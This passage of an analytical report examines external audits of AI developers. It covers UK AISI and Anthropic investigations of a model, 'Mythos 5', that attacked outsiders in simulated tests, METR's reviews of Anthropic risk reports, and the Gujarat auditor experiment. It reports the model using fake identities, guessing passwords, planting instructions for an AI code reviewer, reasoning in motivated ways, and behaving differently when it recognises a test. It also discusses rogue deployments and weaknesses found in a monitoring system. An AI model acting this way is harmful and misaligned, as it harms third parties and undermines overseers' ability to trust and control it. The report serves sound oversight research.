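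Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models whether the maintainer was real, and identified 15 kinds of bad argument that the maintainer was not. Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for Claude in the project in 90 per cent of its answers, though many human programmers use Claude. In 12 per cent, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the setting was simulated. It gave more of these bad arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones, and they all supported the conclusion that let it carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", which is much the same as the biased reasoning Anthropic had described in September.

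Two problems weaken the comparison between models. The researchers drew up the list from arguments they had seen models make, and 14 of the 15 kinds appeared in Mythos 5's answers, so the list may fit that model's arguments best. Bad arguments are also easier to overlook when their conclusion is true.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their words and actions.

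To see whether the behaviour was more general, the researchers reused a test described in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The test has 100 simulated exercises, each beginning after some failed attempts at the task, and records how far a model goes towards attacking an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason models gave for not doing so |
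|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

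A low rate does not necessarily mean that a model is restrained. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mostly because it saw obstacles, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, and its rate might have been higher if the runs had been longer.

### Anthropic's analysis

Anthropic examined the GitHub run in depth and looked at the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 went out of scope. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

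Mythos 5 also misbehaved in the eight other runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them it repeatedly tried to guess the password of the evaluation computer, and in five it expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. It also published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. Anthropic judged the GitHub attack about as serious as Mythos 5's earlier upload to PyPI, although this time the model had tried permitted methods first.

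Anthropic therefore widened the inquiry to more of what Mythos 5 had actually done, while UK AISI widened it to what Mythos 5 and other models would do in simulations.

### Why newer models did better

According to XenoSpectrum, both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved far better. They disagreed about why the newer models did better. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models were being careful because they recognised that they were being tested.

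Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment rather than to the models recognising the test. They do not claim that recognition explains it, so their position is compatible with training having contributed. "Disagreement" is probably too strong a word, since the organisations differ in which possibility they put forward. Anthropic, which trained the models, has an obvious interest in the one it chose.

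UK AISI's own results also make the improvement look narrower. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack in the 100 exercises, but both often continued the attack when they started from the edited summary of the GitHub run. They had improved much less at stopping an attack than at not starting one. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked in either test, and after reading its transcripts, the researchers thought this might be partly because it suspected it was being tested.

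### How testers detect evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues separate it from simulation awareness, the recognition that the surroundings are fake, because the two can distort a result in opposite directions. A model looks worse than it is if it attacks only because it thinks its victims are simulated, and better than it is if it holds back because it thinks somebody is examining its conduct.

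GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and still tried to deliver an attack in 32 per cent. It may have attacked because it thought nothing was real, so the institute is cautious about what the attack rate means for real exercises. But the attacks were out of scope even within the simulation.

Testers have two main ways to detect evaluation awareness. They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or they can ask the model afterwards what the exercise was for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, but when asked, it described the exercise as an alignment test in 45 per cent of its answers. Either it often suspected a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, or the question prompted the suspicion. The later Anthropic models scored much higher on both measures.

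Neither method can show that a model was unaware of being tested, because both depend on what it writes. Anthropic chose case studies for one of its audits from transcripts in which the model had not mentioned a test, but warned that this precaution was far from enough.

Evaluation awareness can make a second test as misleading as the first. Suppose a model would attack in 60 per cent of situations it takes for real and never in those it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 95 per cent of tests. It then attacks in 3 per cent of test runs. A second tester who uses a similar simulation will also find about 3 per cent, and the two results will seem to confirm each other. Choosing a verifier with no ties to the first tester does not remove this shared blind spot, because its cause lies in the model under audit.

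More runs don't help much either. Opus 5.5 delivered no attack in 300 runs. By the rule of three, its true attack rate in exercises like these is probably below 1 per cent, though the limit may be somewhat higher because the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios. But if it recognised the test in nine runs out of ten and always behaved well when it did, only the other 30 runs would be evidence of how it acts when unaware, and the limit on its attack rate in that case would be 10 per cent.

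UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring after the incident. These changes are sensible, but the tighter controls may make the problem worse, because a model may find it easier to recognise a test when more of the internet is missing.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

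The newer Anthropic models mostly wrote that going further would be harmful or out of scope. Better training should lead models to give these reasons, but a model might also give them because it thinks it is being tested, so they don't show which explanation is right.

One useful experiment would be to tell Mythos 5 that the exercise tests its conduct. If its attack rate fell from 60 per cent to almost nothing, awareness of the test alone could explain the newer models' results. If the rate barely changed, training would be the better explanation. Researchers could also make the newer models less aware of being tested, either by using more realistic scenarios or by suppressing the internal activity that accompanies recognition of a test. If attacks reappeared, that would be evidence against the training explanation, but researchers who used suppression would first have to check that it had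 not damaged the model in other ways.

Anthropic could also compare versions of one model that differ only in their training. It came close to this in an experiment with extra exercises on respecting limits, which made Mythos 5's reasoning less biased. The result supports the view that training matters, though the two versions might also differ in how readily they recognise a test. Outsiders can't run this experiment, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they lacked the information about training needed to give a confident explanation.

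Records of ordinary use would avoid the artificial setting, but a model can mistake real use for a simulation. OpenAI found statements suggesting simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real.

Both explanations may be right. Training on artificial dilemmas could make a model more careful and also teach it what artificial dilemmas look like.

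### What the parallel design added

A team that checks another's work afterwards usually reads the first team's conclusions before it starts, and the AuditBench agents showed how much this can narrow a search. Teams that work in parallel can form their own views first. Readers can also compare the two accounts and see that UK AISI was unwilling to credit training with the improvement. If the institute had only reviewed a draft by Anthropic, that doubt might have appeared only as a softened sentence in the company's report.

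UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but Järviniemi and colleagues say that the two groups worked closely and discussed their findings. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic said on the day of the first disclosure that it looked forward to partnering with the institute. The two groups' agreement that Mythos 5 reasons in a biased way is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between isolated teams would be, especially as Anthropic had already published that diagnosis for other incidents.

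The two teams also shared their data. A small number of researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted ones. Both analyses concern runs that the institute's own review had flagged, so neither would reveal an action that the review had missed in the other 34 Mythos 5 runs. There are few enough of those runs for a second team to search them all again.

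UK AISI's methods also depended on Anthropic. The institute used its own version of Anthropic's Petri, and Anthropic's Opus 5 ran the simulations and classified the behavior of the tested models, which included other copies of Opus 5. A model from another developer could have cheaply reclassified a sample of the runs.

The institute also needed the models' full reasoning. In its replays of the GitHub run, the summarised reasoning contained a refusal in 15 to 45 per cent of transcripts, depending on the model. The researchers believe that the separate model that writes the summaries produced these refusals. An outsider with only the summaries could easily have mistaken the refusals for restraint by the model under test.

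Parallel analysis also gives nobody the job of testing the answers, as a sequential check would, because each team asks its own questions. Somebody still needs to rerun UK AISI's experiments without the attack plan in the summary, or examine the evidence for Anthropic's suggestion about training. The institute is giving METR the transcripts and access for a separate review, which could include this work if METR tests the two analyses as well as the incident.

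## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a risk report, a developer argues how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. When METR reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, it checks Anthropic's answer instead of producing its own. It considers whether the conclusion is right and whether the argument supports it, and its answers to these two questions have often differed. In all five of its reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed that the risk was low, but it found serious faults in some of the arguments.

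### Who reviews a report and what they can change

In the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 might act against Anthropic's intentions in ways that help cause a later catastrophe, for example by deliberately doing poor safety research or planting hidden weaknesses in code. They concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible.

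Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR reviewed the drafts. Both had evidence that the public report leaves out, but neither could order a change. They influenced the report by persuading Bowman and colleagues, who wrote it, and through written reviews, which Anthropic published alongside it. Both groups accepted the report's stated level of risk but questioned parts of its reasoning. Bowman and colleagues say the process led them to substantially revise their account of the threats and supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models. They do not accept every criticism, and think more time would have settled some of the disagreements.

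METR started work on 20 August 2025 and received a draft of the internal review shortly afterwards. METR learned from the draft where insiders thought the argument was weak, which probably saved time. But the agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it would be if METR had written its own first.

In August 2026 Anthropic added Claude as another reviewer. The 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) ends its case that the risk from misaligned models is low with a section of about two pages called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Criticism from Claude could be valuable, because a person can check whether a number is wrong or a step doesn't follow without having to trust Claude. Its approval is worth very little on this subject, because a model hiding bad goals would approve a sound report just as a model without them would.

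### The pilot review

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and answered its questions in writing and on calls. METR could not verify all of this information and had to trust, for instance, Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for each new model.

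METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm each one. Several concerned the model's written reasoning. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to keep cheating without writing about it, so people who monitor its reasoning will see nothing wrong.

Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of this training pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outsider's request also led Anthropic to find its own mistake when it later assembled transcripts for METR's investigation of the break-ins. The checklist alone had not been enough, because Anthropic could fill it in without looking very hard.

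METR tried to check the checklist answers with people who had not helped to write them. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the completed checklist, and got permission to interview employees who had not seen it. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a very small sample.

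METR's main disagreement was about reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that some relevant thoughts may not be complex. A model might recognise a test, or leave a bad motive unstated, almost instinctively. Alignment tests could then give a reassuring result with no warning in the written reasoning. METR still thought this unlikely to produce significant risk, because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models had not behaved this way.

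Anthropic had also cited the fact that human and AI auditors had succeeded in finding the planted objective of exploiting reward models. METR found this unsurprising because the resulting behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that Anthropic would catch something rarer or more sophisticated.

Anthropic fixed many of the faults METR found before publishing its report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant, and some of these are new. The revisions improved the report but made it harder for readers to judge how good Anthropic's argument had been before outside review. METR dealt with this in its next two reviews by publishing one document on the version it first received and another on the revised version. It recommended that readers use the one on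 the original.

### Accepting a conclusion without its argument

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, again using an unredacted copy and other materials. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Its main doubt was whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, given that the model might recognise them as tests. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected that there was more.

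METR was confident partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence came from outside the report and had the advantage of not depending on Anthropic's tests. But a developer cannot have it when deciding whether to release a model, and it covers only incidents that somebody notices. Two months earlier, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine during a test, which Anthropic did not discover until August. METR might have reached the same verdict if it had known, since the break-in was not catastrophic and did not happen in public use, but a few weeks without a major incident were still weaker evidence than they seemed.

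The gap between Anthropic's conclusion and its argument was widest in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had cited an internal survey on the model's use. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work involved.

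METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR found Anthropic's planned revisions insufficient and still held, in the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

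On 20 October 2026 Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the part of the August report on misalignment. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

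This position is consistent because Anthropic's case has several parts: its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. If a catastrophe requires all these defences to fail, one strong defence is enough to keep the risk low.

Some invented figures show why the disagreement matters more as models become more capable. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model is badly misaligned at 2 per cent, the chance that such a model is capable of causing a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, and the chance that it would then get past the safeguards at 10 per cent. The product is a risk of two in a million. A reviewer agrees about capability but puts misalignment at 20 per cent and the failure of safeguards at 50 per cent, which gives 100 in a million.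 Both might call the risk low. If the next model is far more capable and both raise the capability figure to 50 per cent, the developer's estimate becomes one in 1,000 and the reviewer's becomes one in 20.

A verdict that depends on limited capability therefore soon goes out of date. In the pilot, Anthropic could say that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. The break-ins that Anthropic found in July 2026 happened in runs of 10 to 34 hours. Anyone citing METR's October agreement to support a later model would need to show that this model is also too weak to do great harm, or that the parts of the argument METR doubted have improved.

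### Automated research and the factor of two

METR had far more evidence for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. The review was part of a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

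METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is meant to give notice before the danger arrives, which means models can cross it while the risk is still low.

Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than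 "less than two".

Both descriptions fit 1.97, but "less than two" also fits 1.2. A sentence can pass an accuracy check and still mislead people about how close a company is to a limit. METR could see the problem only because it had both versions.

METR's own estimate is uncertain too. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that the main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. It gave 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to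 benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's rate of progress to 1.8 times its old level if the overall rate had doubled, and to 2.6 times if it had tripled. It therefore seems about right to call it "plausible" that AI had doubled the pace.

### How much METR could publish

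METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than for its other reviews, but this one gave the public the least evidence to examine. METR says that it could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

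The explanation is believable, since the assessment was about what makes AI research faster, which competitors would like to know. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's, who had seen everything, were unsure how to put it together. Outsiders cannot interpret the hidden evidence themselves, so they have to rely on METR's judgement.

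Readers know about the redactions because METR had negotiated the right to tell them. METR had published a statement of its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. Under the transparency policy for the November work, it could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR therefore included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

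METR had conducted its October review of misalignment under older terms. It based the review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its comments led only to minor changes, none of which altered a conclusion. The published verdict was harsh, which is good evidence that Anthropic did not abuse its veto on this occasion. But readers see only the reviews that a company allows to be published, so a record of published criticism cannot show that a veto is harmless.

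METR had already tried an arrangement without a company veto for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report.

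The Frontier Risk Report also differs from the reviews in that METR built its own argument. A reviewer starts from the claims the developer chose to make and may overlook a danger the developer left out. METR considered whether AI agents working inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small ones in February and March 2026 but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

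Some of the evidence came from attacking the safeguards rather than relying on a description of them. A METR employee had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. These findings are much harder to dismiss than a reviewer's doubt about whether monitoring works.

The companies could leave the pilot silently at any time before approving the use of their information. If a fifth company had taken part, received alarming results and left, the public would not know. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the pilot's design means that the report covers only the four companies that were willing to stay.

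| METR's work | Main evidence | Company's power over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written and spoken answers | Review before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Silent exit and redaction, but no veto | Some supporting details |
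| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction of any part | Nothing |
| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Private report, interviews and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of continuous access an employee has. He compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this access. Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Instead, it lets evaluators see this material so that they can understand the company's systems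 about as well as the company does, and lets them publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

This could remove a weakness of the earlier reviews. In the pilot, METR depended largely on documents Anthropic chose to send and on questions METR knew to ask. A reviewer with a login can find a record that nobody thought to mention, or ask the engineer who ran an experiment about it. That would make METR's information more independent of Anthropic than any risk report can.

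Working closely with a company does less to make evidence public. The November assessment involved eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, but most of the best evidence stayed inside the company. Reviewers who share tools and daily conversations with a company's staff may also come to share their assumptions, and a contract can't fully prevent this.

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, which means, among other things, holding no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Using several evaluators would reduce reliance on METR's judgement, provided they examine the same questions.

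### The dispute over METR's independence

In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it is far too small, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. When METR released its November findings, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) called it "an independent monitoring group".

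Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges contends that a financial auditor with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for the government and can have people punished, so Gyges considers Amodei's comparison with them badly misleading.

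Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are the companies' main product. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, supported the organisation that METR split off from. Coefficient Giving's main backers have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to the company's president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that this money was always likely to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

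The funding chain seems the weaker part of this case. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If the $10 million is part of that total, it is about a seventh, and METR could survive without it. The personal connections are harder to dismiss. Karnofsky co-wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025 with three others, so METR was judging the work of someone who had led a funder of its parent organisation.

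METR had conceded part of the point in May, when it wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. This had influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as how hard to resist redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions and argues that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

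METR deserves credit for these admissions, but they don't answer the objection. Leaving out weak and unflattering claims may be good practice, but an assessor that depends on the company's goodwill will be tempted to judge unflattering claims weak. A reader of the report's summary replied that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

The reviews themselves are better evidence, because an assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have written that a report failed to support its conclusion, or told the public that most of the key evidence was missing. But METR has agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk every time. An honest reviewer would do so if the risk really was low, and so would a reviewer that criticises arguments freely but is reluctant to reject a conclusion. Five reviews of probably low risks cannot show which kind of reviewer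 METR is. A case in which METR thought a model too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagreed would be more revealing.

The complaint about size is largely correct. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35. The November assessment, the most thorough so far, took roughly 28 person-weeks at a company with thousands of employees. This is enough to test an argument and analyse selected data, but not to monitor the company's daily work. Amodei's proposal would require some of that monitoring, because he wants evaluators to report incidents and verify that companies follow their safety practices.

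More staff and stricter rules on conflicts would not resolve a difficulty raised in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of OpenAI's agents, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies do not make standardised claims about the loss of control over AI that somebody could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can compare accounts with an accounting standard, but METR has to decide for itself how much evidence is enough. Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that others can dispute METR's judgement, but the November redactions show how much of it a company may want to withhold.

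## The Gujarat experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

The dispute over METR is about whether ties to a company bias an auditor's judgement. That is hard to settle when nobody can measure what the auditor is judging, but economists have tested it where auditors report a number. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors, as was usual, while others got auditors who had much less reason to please them.

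Gujarat's High Court had introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified private firm to audit them. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler smoke, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. On paper the rules were strict. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. A factory that filed no report could have its water and electricity cut off.

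Even so, factories, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and reportedly as little as 10,000, although a full set of measurements at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one.

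Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. Each auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised by the researchers. To test the auditors' work, engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of readings. They visited unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where it would happen. The colleges could not audit plants of this class, so they weren't competing with the audit firms they checked.

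In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers also used the back-checks as their measure of true pollution. Near the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that this could happen. About six months after the last audits, the researchers separately surveyed emissions under both systems.

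### What the back-checks found

The results were most striking for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke. Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors also reported that 73 per cent of plants fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that narrow range.

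The back-checks did not show this clustering, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than properly measuring a low one. The invented readings therefore hid some clean plants as well as many dirty ones.

The table compares the two systems at the end of the second year. Its first two columns cover all the pollutants together.

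| System | Readings within the limit, auditors | Readings within the limit, back-checks | Particulates just below the limit, auditors | Particulates just below the limit, back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 73% | 19% |
| New | 67% | 62% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 44 per cent of readings were over the limit, but auditors reported only about 15 per cent. Even if every violation they reported was real, they caught only about a third of all violations. Under the new system, the same calculation gives a catch rate of up to 86 per cent. The gap between the shares of readings that auditors and back-checks found over the limit shrank from 29 percentage points to 5. The remaining clustering of particulate readings shows that some auditors were still making numbers up.

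In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole experiment, the same firms reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. A stricter comparison, which accounts for each plant's true pollution, finds a difference in the same direction but is too imprecise to be conclusive.

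The figures for the old system have weaknesses. When choosing which of these plants to back-check, the researchers favoured those whose auditors also worked under the new system, so the 59 per cent may not represent all plants under the old system. Plants also knew when their auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, much as a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Some of the gap could reflect the plants' behaviour rather than the auditors' dishonesty. But plants under the new system also knew the date, and their gap nearly disappeared.

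### Why the dirtiest plants cleaned up

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new system, and nearly all of the measurable improvement was in waste water. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from plants far above it.

This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst polluters, so other plants had little to fear from an honest report. It used these penalties in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where the reading was over ten times the limit.

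The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They believe these readings were genuine because those plants had records of violations. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

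The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. In August 2025, India's environment ministry issued rules that adopt random assignment nationally. According to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a government official's report overrides an auditor's when the two conflict, and nobody has to publish the audits. Officials could therefore set aside an honest finding by an auditor who is independent of the factory without the public learning of it.

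### Choice, pay and checking

The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant under the new system got the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and the researchers doubted that some parts would work alone. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could still bribe an auditor whom the central pool had paid. If plants chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business despite the back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements might skip them.

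The experiment offers some hints about the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the accuracy bonus began. The researchers also reallocated auditors at the start of the year in which the bonus began, so the bonus may not explain the whole increase. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system. This suggests that fear of being caught can improve accuracy even when the plant chooses and pays the auditor, though Duflo and colleagues treat the result as tentative.

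A laboratory experiment better separates the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés had participants play auditors who judged a supplier's treatment of its workers and similar practices from unreliable information. Auditors were more lenient when the supplier both chose and paid them, especially when the information looked bad. Auditors whom the supplier paid but did not choose were no more lenient than others. The chosen auditors did not think better of the supplier, so they seem to have been returning a favour rather than deceiving themselves. A real auditor who depends on a client's fees may feel more pressure than the participants, who had no business to lose.

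The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Italy, where Vannutelli's *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (2022) studied the accountants who audit town budgets. Mayors used to choose them. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw but left the rules on pay unchanged. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli could compare towns that had switched with similar towns that had not yet done so. The data cover 5,603 towns.

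After the switch, the towns' budget surpluses rose by 8 per cent and their debt repayments by 9 per cent. Spending did not fall, and the money came from property tax revenue, which rose by more than 20 per cent, apparently because towns began to pursue owners who had avoided paying. The random draw also reduced auditors' local ties. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31 per cent to under 1 per cent, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7 per cent to 1 per cent.

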